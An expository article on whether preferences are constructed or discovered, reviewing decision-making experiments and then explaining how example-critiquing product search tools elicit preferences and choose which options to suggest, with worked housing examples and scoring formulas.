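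The wording of the questions could explain part of the fading. Questions asked at the time of the decision named the employer ("At Bonnie's Best, you will be given a medium sized cubicle"), while those in the first and last questionnaires were about cubicles in general. A student might object less to a cubicle that comes with a better salary, then return to her first rating when the question is about cubicles in general. Simon and colleagues acknowledge the difference in wording but doubt it could have moved all the features in the predicted direction.

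They also found that students usually chose the job their first ratings favoured. The shifts made an existing lead larger and didn't reverse it. In the casino, by contrast, people ranked the same pair of bets in opposite ways. This difference suggests that the students had some view about commutes and salaries before the offers arrived.

Other effects last or change over time. When Hoch left time between people listing their reasons and making a prediction, the reasons they listed second influenced the prediction more than those they listed first. Weber and Johnson describe research by Vicki Morwitz and others in which people who had answered a single question about whether they intended to buy a computer bought about a third more computers over the following months. The extra purchases show that asking a question can affect what people do months later, but they don't prove that it gave people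 a new preference, because it may have reminded those who already wanted a computer.

Simon and colleagues expect shifts in preference to last longer when the attributes are new to the person, as they are for someone buying a first pushchair, or when the person keeps reconsidering the decision. A driver who regrets his choice of car, for example, may reconsider it every time he buys petrol. Students who imagine a job and are then told it is no longer available have little reason to keep thinking about it.

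### Whether practice settles preferences

If new attributes leave a longer trace, then preferences may start out constructed and become stable with experience. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, tested this with unpleasant noises, since few people have ready preferences among those. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a payment for listening to it. The 84 participants began in one of four ways:

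- They read descriptions of noises.
- They read the descriptions and heard the noises.
- They made easy choices, between two noises that were identical except that one paid more.
- They made hard choices, in which a better payment meant a louder or longer noise.

All of them then made 45 choices between pairs of new noises, listened to each noise they chose, and rated all ten. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever someone chose a noise and later rated it below the one they had turned down. Among participants who began by listening without choosing, violations fell from 35% of the first nine choices to 21% of the last nine.

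Hoeffler and Ariely's experiment gives only weak support to their conclusion that hard choices stabilise preferences fastest, because the planned comparisons between the groups' total violations were not significant. The effect on confidence was much clearer. People who had begun with easy choices felt surer of their later choices than people who had begun with hard ones, but were no more consistent. They may have taken the ease of the first task as a sign that they knew what they wanted.

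In another of their experiments, 39 students made twelve choices, each from a different set of three microwave ovens, and then rated all six ovens that had appeared. In the first six choices, they picked an oven that they later rated below another in the set 60% of the time, close to the roughly 67% expected from picking at random. In the last six, they still did so 49% of the time. As they went on, they decided faster and became more confident about how much price, capacity and power mattered to them.

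Even the improvement from 60% to 49% has two possible explanations. The students may have settled on what they wanted, or their preferences may have kept changing, in which case the last choices would agree best with the final ratings because the students made them closest in time. A second set of ratings a week later would have helped distinguish these explanations.

### Seeing the attributes first

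Carlson and Bond tried to protect people from irrelevant influences by having them think about the attributes before they saw any options. In their first experiment, 68 students chose between a cheaper backpack and a more comfortable one. The corners of the pages had pictures of either dollar bills, meant to draw attention to price, or clouds, meant to draw attention to comfort. Before seeing the backpacks, half of the students read a list of the forms that each attribute can take. The forms of comfort, for example, included canvas, nylon and rubber, and padding between half an inch and an inch and a half thick. The list did not indicate what the two backpacks would be like.

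Carlson and Bond expected students to react to each item as they read it ("I like nylon") and to use these reactions later, so that the pictures would have less influence. They used the same method on the choice between holidays described above and on a choice between two hotels, sometimes adding a third hotel that was clearly worse than one of the two. In a fourth experiment, they gave students no list and asked them to write their own. The table shows how much the percentage choosing a given option changed when the irrelevant influence changed.

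| What changed | Without a list | With a list |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar bills instead of clouds | 36 points | −21 points |
| "Keep" instead of "cancel" | 20 points | 3 points |
| Inferior third hotel added | 24 points | −7 points |
| Inferior third hotel added (students wrote their own list) | 20 points | 3 points |

Carlson and Bond report that each influence had a significant effect without a list but not with one. Their claim depends on whether the two effects differ from each other, which can be calculated from the percentages and the numbers of students. In the first experiment, the difference is about three times its standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance. In the other three, it is between 1.1 and 1.8 times the standard error, so none would be convincing alone. All four differences are in the same direction, and together they are good evidence that the lists reduced the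 influence of the pictures, the instructions and the extra hotel.

It is less clear that the lists brought out what people really wanted. When students chose between only two hotels, without the inferior one, 55% of those without a list chose the hotel it was designed to help, compared with 82% of those given a list. Reading the list raised that hotel's share by as much as adding the inferior hotel had. An item on the list, such as a swim-up bar, may have given students an idea of what to look for. When students wrote their own lists, the share barely changed (56% and 58%), which is some reason to let people name the attributes themselves if they know enough.

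Carlson and Bond also timed how quickly 89 students rated features of a holiday. Students took 4.41 seconds on average for features they had seen before and 4.55 seconds for new ones. This fits the idea that they had already formed opinions about the features they had seen, though the difference could also arise because people read a phrase faster the second time.

The best evidence that thinking ahead helps comes from a 1980 study by Wright and Kriewall, which Carlson and Bond describe. The study used surveys of high-school students to predict which colleges they would apply to up to a year later. Before answering, some students read a list of college features and some sample profiles, thought about what they wanted and made a practice choice. Their answers predicted their applications better than the other students' answers did. Applications are a better test than another answer in the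 same session because they show whether the preference lasted.

### Consistent prices from an arbitrary start

Agreement between a person's answers can also mislead. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students whether they would buy various products at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a better wine than for a lesser one.

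The students' prices therefore depended on an arbitrary number, but the differences between the prices made sense. An economist who saw only each student's ranking of the products would find nothing wrong.

In another experiment, Ariely and his co-authors first asked people whether they would listen to an annoying noise again for 10 cents or for 50 cents. Then they asked people to state the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. Those first asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, and those first asked about 10 cents wanted about 40. Both groups wanted more when the noise was longer. Everyone had already heard a sample of the noise, so the two groups didn't differ in what they knew about it. Weber and Johnson cite this research as evidence that such effects can persist despite experience, market feedback and incentives for accuracy.

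Later attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the experiment with the noises and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how far an arbitrary number usually moves a price. One solid case would be enough to show that orderly answers don't prove a person had settled values before the questions began, but the problem matters less often if the effect is weak.

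### Simonson's objection

By 2008, Itamar Simonson, who had published well-known demonstrations of constructed preferences, thought the field had taken the idea too far. His example was a pillow he liked as soon as he came across it in a shop. He took this as a sign of an inherent preference that had been dormant until he found the right object. Similarly, someone could be disposed to enjoy a games console with a motion-sensitive remote control before ever seeing one.

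Simonson objects that researchers choose tasks in which people are likely to construct preferences, then draw conclusions about preferences in general. He doesn't deny that people construct them. People find it hard to judge a single value, such as whether 1.3 cubic feet is a good size for a microwave, so they rely on whatever comparison is at hand. An experimenter who controls the comparisons can then change their answers. These experiments weren't designed to find lasting likes and dislikes, so we can't conclude from them that people have none.

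The experiments in this section support part of his complaint. The researchers had adjusted the two jobs, the two hotels and the two backpacks to be closely matched. If one option had been a clear favourite, a picture of a cloud could have made little difference. In addition, most participants were students making imaginary choices, often about things they would never own.

Kivetz and colleagues largely agree with Simonson, but would rather speak of dispositions towards broad qualities such as comfort, speed or sweetness. A child who has never eaten chocolate can't prefer it to broccoli, but she may have a disposition towards sweet food, which becomes a preference once she has tasted both. Likewise, a buyer may always want a faster computer but only work out in the shop how much a particular processor is worth to him.

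They also point out that constructed preferences depend on inherent ones. An inferior third hotel can help a better one only if the customer already regards a bigger pool as better than a smaller one. One way to combine the two kinds is a formula that Tversky and Simonson had proposed in 1993:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S)

Here V is the value a person puts on option x when it appears in the set of options S. v(x) is the part of that value that stays the same whatever else is on offer, g(x, S) is the part that depends on the other options, and θ is the weight on g(x, S). If θ is zero, the person behaves as the classical theory requires. The larger θ is, the more the person's answer depends on which options the questioner shows.

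The formula makes the disagreement easier to measure but doesn't resolve it. A researcher can show the same hotel in different sets, estimate how much its appeal changes, and count the rest of its appeal as v(x). But if people construct a preference the same way in every set the researcher tries, that preference will also be counted in v(x). Kivetz and colleagues concede that it is currently hard to test whether a given choice came from a disposition. Perhaps Simonson had always been disposed to like such a pillow, or perhaps something he didn't notice in the shop made it attractive.

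Bettman, Luce and Payne replied to Simonson in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008). They argue that constructed preferences can be stable, because a person who uses the same method on the same materials will get the same result each time. They also argue that Simonson's notion of an inherent preference is unclear. They would rather study the conditions under which preferences become stable than ask which preferences were there from the start.

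They add that context can affect how people experience a thing, as well as how they expect to experience it. Suppose a guest enjoys a wine more because he believes it is expensive. His enjoyment is real, but it doesn't show what he would think of the wine without that belief. This is a problem for Simonson's pillow example, because his evidence for an inherent preference is how much he liked the pillow when he first tried it.

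### Discovered or built?

The economist Charles Plott, who had tried with David Grether to get rid of preference reversals, later defended the classical theory in a different way. According to his discovered preference hypothesis (1996), people have consistent preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to find out what they are. Their first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive, but with experience their answers become more deliberate and closer to the theory's predictions. On this view, inconsistent answers from beginners are not evidence against the theory.

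Like Simonson, Plott thinks people already have some inclination before they are asked. But a disposition in Simonson's sense might be as vague as a liking for sweet things, whereas Plott's hypothesis requires preferences definite enough to rank any two options. His hypothesis is therefore bolder and easier to test.

Discovery and construction both predict that answers will settle with practice, but they differ on where. If people discover their preferences, two people with the same tastes and enough experience should end up at the same figure, even if one started from a high price and the other from a low one. If people build their preferences, the starting price may still affect the final figure.

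The noise experiments by Ariely and his co-authors come close to testing this. Their results favour construction, since people who had just heard the noise still asked for more or less money depending on the first figure mentioned, but the failed replications weaken that evidence. The auctions for bets give little support to discovery, because Braga and colleagues found that the consistency did not last.

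Simon's job seekers fit Plott's hypothesis better. Their ratings shifted when they made a decision, and most later returned to their earlier levels. But they were rating commutes, holidays and salaries, and nearly everyone already knows that a short commute is better than a long one. Such preferences seem latent, and people don't need to discover or build them. A taste for sweetness or a dislike of a particular noise seems more like something people discover when they first taste or hear it. People most plausibly construct preferences when they have to put a number on such likes and dislikes, such as how much extra salary would make up for a commute seventeen minutes longer.

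Hoeffler and Ariely point out that most people dislike their first beer and begin with light, sweet ones, while experienced drinkers often prefer bitter ones. It is simpler to say that drinking beer changed what these people liked. On this account, someone who had spent those years drinking tea would have ended up with different preferences. An economist could say instead that the drinkers had always liked bitterness and took years to discover it, but the novice's dislike was not a mistake about how the beer tasted to him.

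Plott's hypothesis also applies only where people can practise. A trader can price the same bet many times and learn from each result, but a patient usually chooses between two operations only once, and most people who put a money value on a wetland never find out whether they would have been willing to pay it. Even if these people have consistent preferences, they have to answer without the practice they would need to discover them.

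## How criticising an example brings out a preference

Someone who rents a flat once every few years gets little practice at choosing one, but she can look at several before signing and say what is wrong with each. Since the early 1980s, computer scientists have built search tools that work this way, using a method they call example critiquing. The tool shows the user a few options from its catalogue, and she responds with critiques, which are objections to an option or wishes about it, such as "too dark" or "like this, but cheaper". The tool then uses her critiques to find better options.

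### Why people notice a violated preference

Pu and Chen (2008), in *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems*, observe that people are unaware of some of their preferences until they see an option that violates them. In their example, a traveller booking a flight says nothing about where he would change planes until the tool offers him a connection through an airport he dislikes. Pu and Faltings, in *Personalized Navigation of Heterogeneous Product Spaces using SmartClient*, had earlier given Heathrow as an example of an airport that a traveller might hate without thinking to mention it.

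A traveller who sees an itinerary with a connection through Heathrow can object to that airport, whereas a form that asks which airports he would rather avoid makes him think of every airport he might pass through. He can also object to the itinerary's price, airline or departure time. In *Intelligent Profiling by Example*, Shearin and Lieberman found 21 features that Boston rental adverts commonly mentioned. A single advert can therefore give a reader up to 21 features to react to, and she has to respond only to the ones she cares about.

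The itinerary also shows him that he will change planes at Heathrow if he accepts it without comment, whereas leaving a box on a form blank has no consequence he can see. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) assumes that users avoid unnecessary effort and state a further preference only when they expect it to affect the results.

Both explanations are plausible, but the observation comes from experience building search tools, not from an experiment comparing an example that violates a preference with a plain reminder. The question "Do you mind changing at Heathrow?" might have worked just as well, though someone would have had to know to ask it.

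The designers' best examples are of latent preferences, which people already had but forgot to mention, although the designers often cite research on constructed preferences to explain why their method works. A man who hates Heathrow already hated it before he opened the booking tool. Shearin and Lieberman describe a tenant who knows he has a dog but doesn't mention it until he hears about a flat and asks, "What about my dog?" A better candidate for a constructed preference is the tenant who sees an eat-in kitchen in an advert and realises that she wants one, though she may already have been disposed to like such kitchens.

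### From a first wish to a final choice

A person using one of these tools goes through the following steps:

1. She states a few wishes, such as a destination, a date and a low price.
2. The tool ranks its catalogue by those wishes and shows her the best matches.
3. She criticises whatever she dislikes about them, in any order.
4. The tool adds each critique to its preference model, the record of the preferences she has stated so far.
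5. The tool ranks the catalogue again and shows her new examples, and she goes back to step 3.
6. When she no longer expects to get a better option by saying more, she picks one.

SmartClient, the system that Pu and Faltings describe, showed travellers 30 itineraries in each round. It started from a profile of wishes that rarely change, such as preferred airlines and few stops, so travellers only had to add wishes specific to the trip.

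Sometimes no option satisfies every wish. Pu and Chen point out that a user who gets the reply "nothing found" learns very little about what to ask for instead. SmartClient showed the itineraries that came closest and marked the violated wishes in red, so a traveller who wanted to leave late and arrive early could see which of the two he had to give up. In user studies that Pu and Chen cite, everyone changed at least one of their initial preferences. A preference model therefore has to let people withdraw earlier preferences as well as add new ones.

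### When a direct question gets the wrong answer

A questionnaire can record the wrong preference even when the person knows exactly what she wants. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney wrote about means objectives, which are things people ask for because they believe they will get them something else. Viappiani and colleagues show how a means objective can mislead a search, using a student who has to choose among seven places to live:

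| Option | Rent (Swiss francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 400 | room | 17 | yes |
| o2 | 500 | room | 32 | yes |
| o3 | 600 | apartment | 14 | no |
| o4 | 600 | studio | 5 | no |
| o5 | 650 | apartment | 32 | no |
| o6 | 700 | studio | 2 | yes |
| o7 | 800 | apartment | 7 | no |

She wants a low rent, no furniture and a journey of less than ten minutes. She doesn't mind whether she lives in a room, a studio or an apartment. No option is ideal, but on balance she would like o4 best.

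Suppose a website begins by asking her which type she wants. She has no preference, but she thinks an apartment is the most likely to be unfurnished, so she answers "apartment". The apartments (o3, o5 and o7) are all unfurnished, but her answer counts against o4, an unfurnished studio. If the website shows her only apartments, her best choices are o3, which is too far away, and o7, which costs 200 francs more than o4 and is two minutes farther from the university.

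Travel sites can cause the same mistake by asking for a departure time. *Agile Preference Models based on Soft Constraints*, by Faltings, Pu and Zhang, gives the example of a man who has to be at his destination at 15:00. He assumes the trip takes about five hours with a change of plane, so he asks to leave at 10:00 and never hears about a new direct flight that leaves at 12:30 and lands at 14:30. Similarly, Pu and Chen mention a driver who wants room for baggage, decides this means a minivan, and so may overlook estate cars.

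Asking these people again would not expose the mistake, because they would sincerely give the same answer. Their mistakes also don't depend on preferences being constructed. The student could have had a settled wish for an unfurnished home and still have answered "apartment", because she has to translate her wish into the website's terms without knowing what is in its catalogue. In *Effective Interaction Principles for Online Product Search Environments*, Pu, Faltings and Torrens conclude that a tool should let people state preferences on any attribute, in any order, and should never require a particular one.

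Examples reduce this risk but don't remove it. After seeing the furnished room o1, the student could still say "show me apartments instead". Keeney also warned people to work out what they value before turning to the alternatives, whereas example critiquing shows them alternatives almost immediately. Carlson and Bond's experiments give his warning some support, since students who thought about the attributes first were less easily swayed by irrelevant pictures and extra hotels. A tool can partly meet this objection by asking people what they want, in their own terms, before it shows them anything.

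### Why the tool has to keep earlier critiques

Some critiquing tools have no preference model. They keep only the option on display and respond to each critique by finding the most similar option that satisfies it. Viappiani and colleagues use the student to show what can go wrong. She begins by asking for the lowest rent, and the tool shows her one option at a time.

| What the student says | Shown without a preference model | Shown with a preference model |
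|---|---|---|
| "The lowest rent" | o1 | o1 |
| "I want it unfurnished" | o3 | o3 |
| "It has to be within ten minutes" | o7 | o4 |
| "That's too expensive" | o3 | (she has already found o4) |

Without a preference model, the tool goes from o3 to o7 because both are apartments. When she objects to the rent of o7, the tool looks for something similar but cheaper and returns to o3, because it has kept no record that she wanted to be within ten minutes of the university. If she repeats her earlier critique, she gets o7 again, and she can keep alternating between the two without ever seeing o4.

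A tool with a preference model keeps a record of her wish for a low rent when she asks for an unfurnished place. Options o3 and o4 are then tied, because both are unfurnished and cost 600 francs, and the tool happens to show o3. Her wish for a short journey breaks the tie.

This result hardly depends on how much weight she gives each wish. On rent, furniture and the ten-minute limit, o4 is at least as good as o3, o5, o6 and o7 in every respect and better in at least one. Only the two rooms are cheaper than o4, and o1 is the better of those. So o4 is her best choice if she would pay 200 francs more than for o1 to get an unfurnished place near the university.

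The cycle is more fragile, because it arises only if the tool treats an apartment at 800 francs as more similar to o3 than a studio at 600 is. The student must also make one critique at a time and keep the same approach when o3 comes up again. If she could reply to o7 with "cheaper, but still within ten minutes", only o4 and o6 would qualify, and o4 is unfurnished like o7. The example shows that a tool without a preference model can trap its user, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

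### How critiques become numbers

To rank options by several critiques at once, the tool has to turn each critique into a number. Viappiani and colleagues use soft constraints, which are functions that measure how badly an option violates a preference. For a user who wants at least 30 square metres but might accept slightly less, the penalty for a flat of x square metres is:

- 1 if x is less than 25
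- 0.2 × (30 − x) if x is between 25 and 30
- 0 if x is more than 30

A flat of 28 square metres therefore gets a penalty of 0.4, and one of 24 gets the full penalty of 1. If the user later sees a very large flat and says she wants no more than 50 square metres, the tool adds a second function, which is 0 up to 50 square metres, rises by 0.2 for each extra square metre, and stays at 1 above 55. The tool sums the two penalties, so a flat of 52 square metres gets 0 + 0.4 = 0.4.

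Penalties for different attributes add up in the same way. Suppose the user also wants an unfurnished flat, and any furnished one gets a penalty of 1. A furnished flat of 28 square metres then has a total penalty of 1.4 and an unfurnished one of 26 square metres has 0.8, so the smaller flat ranks higher. A tool can also rank options by their largest single penalty, but Faltings and colleagues almost always used a weighted sum because it best matched their users' sense that a strength can make up for a weakness.

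Because the tool only adds up scores, the order of the critiques doesn't matter. In an example from Faltings and colleagues, a car buyer first says that he likes red, so red cars get 1 point. He then learns that black is available and likes it even more, so black cars get 2 points. Later he sees a green car and dislikes it, so green cars get −1. A questionnaire that asked him to score all three colours at the start would have produced the same totals. But with critiques, he needs an opinion on green only if he comes across a green car. If he stops liking red, he can also withdraw that preference without changing the other two.

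Most of these numbers come from the designers, who choose figures that suit most people. A user who says "too small" has not specified a margin of five square metres, or decided that being five square metres short is exactly as bad as having somebody else's furniture. She states only the part of a preference that people usually know, such as whether more space is better than less, and the tool fills in how much each preference counts against the others. Viappiani and colleagues accept that these figures will be wrong for some users, so they show several of the highest-ranked options and let the user make the final trade-off by choosing among them.

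People can also add a preference because they see something they like. Faltings and colleagues describe a user considering four flats, none of which scores above 0, the lowest score she would accept. One, in the suburb of Renens, loses 100 points because it costs 800 francs when she wanted to pay 700. It gains 100 for its size and nothing for its location, so its total is 0. Then she notices that the bus stop is two minutes away and adds a preference, worth 100 points, for a bus stop within three minutes. This raises the flat's score to 100, so she can take it.

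She may always have cared about buses and only needed a reminder, or she may have formed the preference to justify accepting a flat. It favours only one of the four flats, and she stated it when she needed a reason to accept one. Simon's students similarly raised their ratings of the features of the job they were leaning towards. The preference model would contain the same entry whether she had remembered the preference or just formed it.

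### The early critiquing systems

Chen and Pu, in *Experiments on the Preference-Based Organization Interface in Recommender Systems*, trace critiquing to a 1982 database tool from Xerox. Williams and Tou, in *RABBIT*, based the tool on a theory of how people search their own memories. People start with a partial description, an example comes to mind, and the example reminds them of what they left out. Someone looking for a computer would describe it roughly, and RABBIT would show him a machine that fitted the description. If it was the wrong machine, seeing it reminded him that his description was incomplete and showed him which part to correct. RABBIT did not guess what he disliked, so he had to pick out the features he wanted to require or prohibit.

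The FindMe systems appeared in the 1990s. *Knowledge-Based Navigation of Complex Information Spaces* (Burke, Hammond and Young, 1996) presents them mainly through RentMe, a guide to rental apartments in Chicago. Users responded to an apartment by clicking on a "tweak" such as "cheaper" or "nicer". The system discarded every apartment that failed the tweak and sorted the rest by similarity to the one on display. This is the method that could send the student in circles.

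In *The Wasabi Personal Shopper*, Burke (1999) imagines a man using a later version to replace a Pinot Noir he has just finished. It offers him a similar wine for $45, he clicks the button for a lower price, and he buys one that costs $10 less. His click shows that he wants to spend less, though he never names a budget. To find similar wines, the system compared them by type, then price, then quality and so on. This resembles the lexicographic rule, except that the designers chose the order of importance.

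The Automated Travel Assistant, which Linden, Hanks and Lesh described in 1997, kept a model of each traveller's preferences. It showed travellers the three flights that best matched their stated wishes, plus the cheapest flight and the shortest. Pu and colleagues thought five examples were far too few, and their own system, SmartClient, showed 30.

Shearin and Lieberman's Apt Decision, from 2001, let people drag any feature of a Boston apartment into one of twelve slots, six for things they liked and six for things they disliked. When a user chose between two apartments, the program could also fill up to three slots itself with features that only the chosen one had. This saved effort but brought back the guesswork that RABBIT had avoided, since the program might add a dishwasher to the profile of a tenant who had chosen an apartment for its parking space. She could move or delete the entry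 if she noticed it.

Changing one attribute at a time could also waste people's effort. Chen and Pu describe a shopper who keeps asking for something cheaper until the price is right, and only then finds that the processor is too slow and she has to go back. In the 2000s, dynamic critiquing systems began to offer combinations of changes that matched products in the catalogue, such as "cheaper, with a slower processor". A successor, incremental critiquing, also checked each new product against the user's earlier critiques.

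### Volunteered and demanded preferences

Classical elicitation methods ask people to state their preferences directly. An analyst might ask the student whether, all else being equal, she would prefer a 30-square-metre place an hour from the centre or a 20-square-metre place five minutes from it, and then ask many similar questions. Viappiani and colleagues accept that her answers can give a precise model of her preferences, but only if she already knows her trade-offs well enough to answer. If she doesn't, she will probably answer anyway, and the analyst will record a non-attitude that looks just like a real preference.

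In example critiquing, users volunteer their preferences. A student with no view on size can ignore it, and the preference model will contain nothing about it. People also choose what to mention first, which a fixed questionnaire prevents. Shearin and Lieberman suggest that someone who starts with price may be willing to compromise on location, though they admit such clues are unreliable. What people mention first also depends on what they see first. The woman in front of the brick wall, for example, began to insist on light.

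A tool that waits for people to volunteer preferences can't easily tell what their silence means. The student may say nothing about size because she doesn't care, because every flat so far has been big enough, or because she hasn't thought about it. Pu and Faltings wrote that if users find nothing to criticise, "they have already found what they were looking for". Viappiani and colleagues later gave a counterexample. A shopper asks for a cheap laptop, and every laptop the tool shows her weighs about three kilograms. None seems heavy next to the others, so she doesn't mention weight and buys one of them, although the catalogue may contain a lighter model that would suit her better. She can't object to the weight until the tool shows her a lighter laptop, and nothing in her request for a low price would lead it to show one.

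## How a system chooses which examples to show

The shopper who never mentioned weight, because every laptop she saw was heavy, stopped her search too early. Viappiani and colleagues compare a search like hers to hill-climbing. She keeps stating preferences as long as each one seems to improve the results, and stops when none does. She ends up with a heavy laptop, which is a local optimum, just as a walker who only goes uphill will reach the top of some hill but may miss a higher one across the valley.

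If a shopper has asked only for a low price, showing her more of the best matches might not help her notice that she also cares about weight, since the twenty cheapest laptops may all be heavy. Viappiani and colleagues divide the screen between candidates, which fit the preferences she has stated so far, and suggestions, which may prompt her to state another. Hundreds of laptops differ from the candidates in some way, so the system needs a rule for choosing which ones to suggest.

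### When people bother to state a preference

In the researchers' prototype, stating a preference took two selections and two clicks. If people make that effort only when they expect it to help, the shopper will mention weight only if she can see laptops of different weights and might buy at least one of the light ones. That laptop must also not already be the best match, because then she could choose it without saying anything more.

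Under the look-ahead principle, a system should suggest options that are likely to become the best once the user states one more preference, but are not the best under those stated so far. For a user who has asked for a cheap laptop, a light one that costs slightly more than the heavy ones would qualify. A light one at five times the price probably wouldn't, because few such users would consider it.

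In *The Lookahead Principle for Preference Elicitation*, Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006) call the principle a heuristic that they cannot formally prove, and they look for evidence in 100 logs of people searching for student housing. When people stated a new preference, a home on the screen already satisfied it, at least partly, 79% of the time. This suggests that people more often realise what they want by seeing an option that has it than by seeing only options that lack it. But the screen showed six homes, and at least one of six will satisfy almost any wish about furniture or bathrooms, so the percentage might have been high even if the display had no influence on what people said.

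### How one more preference can make an option the best

Which option is best depends on how much the new preference matters to the user, and the tool can't know that before she has stated it. Viappiani and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition that needs no weights. One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every stated preference and better on at least one. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option dominates it. If the tool adds up weighted penalties, the top-ranked option is always Pareto-optimal, since any option that dominated it would have a lower total penalty. (This can fail if the tool ranks options by their largest single penalty. A flat with penalties of 0.7 and 0.5 then ties with one that has 0.7 and 0.2, although the second flat dominates the first.)

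Suppose the student from the housing example has asked only for a low rent. Each home then dominates every more expensive one, so the cheapest, the furnished room o1, is the only Pareto-optimal option. The unfurnished studio o4 costs 600 francs, and the only homes that dominate it are o1, at 400 francs, and o2, which is also furnished and costs 500. If she then says she wants an unfurnished place, o4 beats both on that preference, and no home dominates it any more.

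In general, a dominated option becomes Pareto-optimal after one new preference if and only if, on that preference,

- it is strictly better than every option that dominated it, and
- it is no worse than any option that was tied with it on all the earlier preferences.

Both conditions are necessary. If a dominating option is at least as good on the new preference, it still dominates, because it was already at least as good on all the old ones and better on one of them. If a tied option is better on the new preference, it now dominates, because it is equal on all the old ones.

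The conditions are also sufficient. Any option that dominates ours after the change must be at least as good on all the old preferences, so before the change it either dominated ours or tied with it. If it dominated ours before, it no longer can, because ours is better on the new preference. If it was tied, it would have to be better on the new preference, which the second condition rules out.

The housing logs allow a stricter test of the look-ahead principle. Of the critiques that matched something on the screen, 49% (about 39% of all critiques) also made a dominated option on the screen Pareto-optimal. So people often state preferences in the situation the principle describes, but they also state many when no dominated option on the screen would become Pareto-optimal.

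### Counting the options that stand in the way

The tool doesn't know what the next preference will be, so it has to estimate how likely each option is to meet these conditions. Suppose n other options dominate or tie with a given option. The simplest method is to assume that a new preference has the same probability p of stopping any one of them from dominating or tying with it, and that these chances are independent. The probability of stopping all n is then pⁿ, which is highest when n is smallest. So the tool suggests the options that have the fewest others dominating or tying with them.

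For the student, this counting rule picks o2, because only o1 dominates it. But o2 is a poor suggestion because it is a furnished room like o1, costs 100 francs more, and is 32 minutes from the university instead of 17. Only someone who wanted to live farther away could prefer it. An option just below the best match will often be dominated by few others and offer little new.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, because options that dominate the same home are often similar. A single wish for an unfurnished place puts o4 above both o1 and o2, so being dominated by two homes is hardly worse for o4 than being dominated by one.

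### A score for each option

The probabilistic strategy takes account of what the options are like. It considers every attribute on which the user has not yet stated a preference, and uses two probabilities for each attribute i. Pᵢ is the probability that she has a hidden preference on that attribute. δᵢ is the probability that such a preference, if she has one, would favour this option over all those that dominate it. The attribute therefore makes the option Pareto-optimal with probability Pᵢδᵢ and fails to do so with probability 1 − Pᵢδᵢ. If the attributes are independent, the probability that they all fail is the product of these terms, and the option's score is

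F = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − Pᵢδᵢ)

The tool calculates δ differently for different kinds of attribute. For a category such as furnished or unfurnished, it assumes that the user favours one value and that each value is equally likely to be the favourite. δ is then 1 divided by the number of values, or 0 if a dominating option has the same value.

The user may want a numerical attribute, such as the distance to the university, to be above or below some limit. The tool gives both the same probability and assumes that the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. The distances in the catalogue run from 2 to 32 minutes, a range of 30. Home o4 is 5 minutes away and the nearest home that dominates it is 17 minutes away, so a user who wants a short journey will prefer o4 on distance if her limit falls in the 12-minute gap between them. The probability of this is δ = ½ × 12/30 = 0.2. A wider gap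 is more likely to contain the limit, so options that differ more from the ones that dominate them score higher.

Some people prefer a value in the middle, such as a flight that lands around noon. An option then wins if it is closer to the ideal than every option that dominates it. If the dominating flights land at 10:00 and 16:00, a flight that lands at 13:00 wins for any ideal time between 11:30 and 14:30.

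Viappiani and colleagues set every P to 0.5 and score the seven homes after the student has asked only for a low rent. The last column of the table corrects one of their figures.

| Option | Homes that dominate it | δ for type | δ for distance | δ for furniture | Published score | Score with ⅓ for type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o2 | o1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| o3 | o1, o2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.451 | 0.391 |
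| o4 | o1, o2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.494 | 0.438 |
| o5 | o1 to o4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o6 | o1 to o5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| o7 | o1 to o6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For o4, the published score is 1 − (1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.10)(1 − 0.25) = 0.494. It uses 0.5 for the type of accommodation, but the researchers' own formula gives one third because there are three types (room, studio and apartment). The correction lowers the scores of o3 and o4 without changing their order, because the two homes have the same δ for type and for furniture, and o4 is ahead on distance. Their rents are also the same, but on these assumptions neither home stops the other from becoming Pareto-optimal.

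So o4, the home that the student would like best if she had stated all her preferences, gets the highest score. *Stimulating Preference Expression using Suggestions*, an earlier article by Viappiani, Faltings and colleagues, also proposed a rule between counting and the full score. It counts the attributes on which an option differs in the right way from everything that dominates it. Both o3 and o4 do so on all three attributes, so only the full score, which also measures the size of the difference, can separate them.

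Someone could still want a home that scores zero. o7 is an apartment seven minutes from the university, and it would be Pareto-optimal for someone who wanted both an apartment and a journey of under ten minutes. Either preference alone wouldn't make it Pareto-optimal, because o3 is a cheaper apartment and o4 is cheaper and closer. The score covers only one new preference at a time, so it leaves out this combination. If the student asks for an apartment first, only o3 and o5 still dominate o7, and o7's score rises above zero in the next round.

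### Why extreme or varied examples do worse

Earlier systems had simpler ways to show people what else was available. The Automated Travel Assistant added extreme examples, such as the first and last flights of the day. In the housing catalogue, o6 is an extreme example because it is only two minutes from the university. But it costs 700 francs and is furnished, so it may lead the student to think she can live close by only if she pays a lot more and accepts a furnished place. However, o4 is five minutes away, unfurnished and 100 francs cheaper. Extreme options also often have something wrong with them, such as a very cheap room whose tenant has to work for the family. A tool would also need two of them for every attribute, one at each end, which would soon fill the screen.

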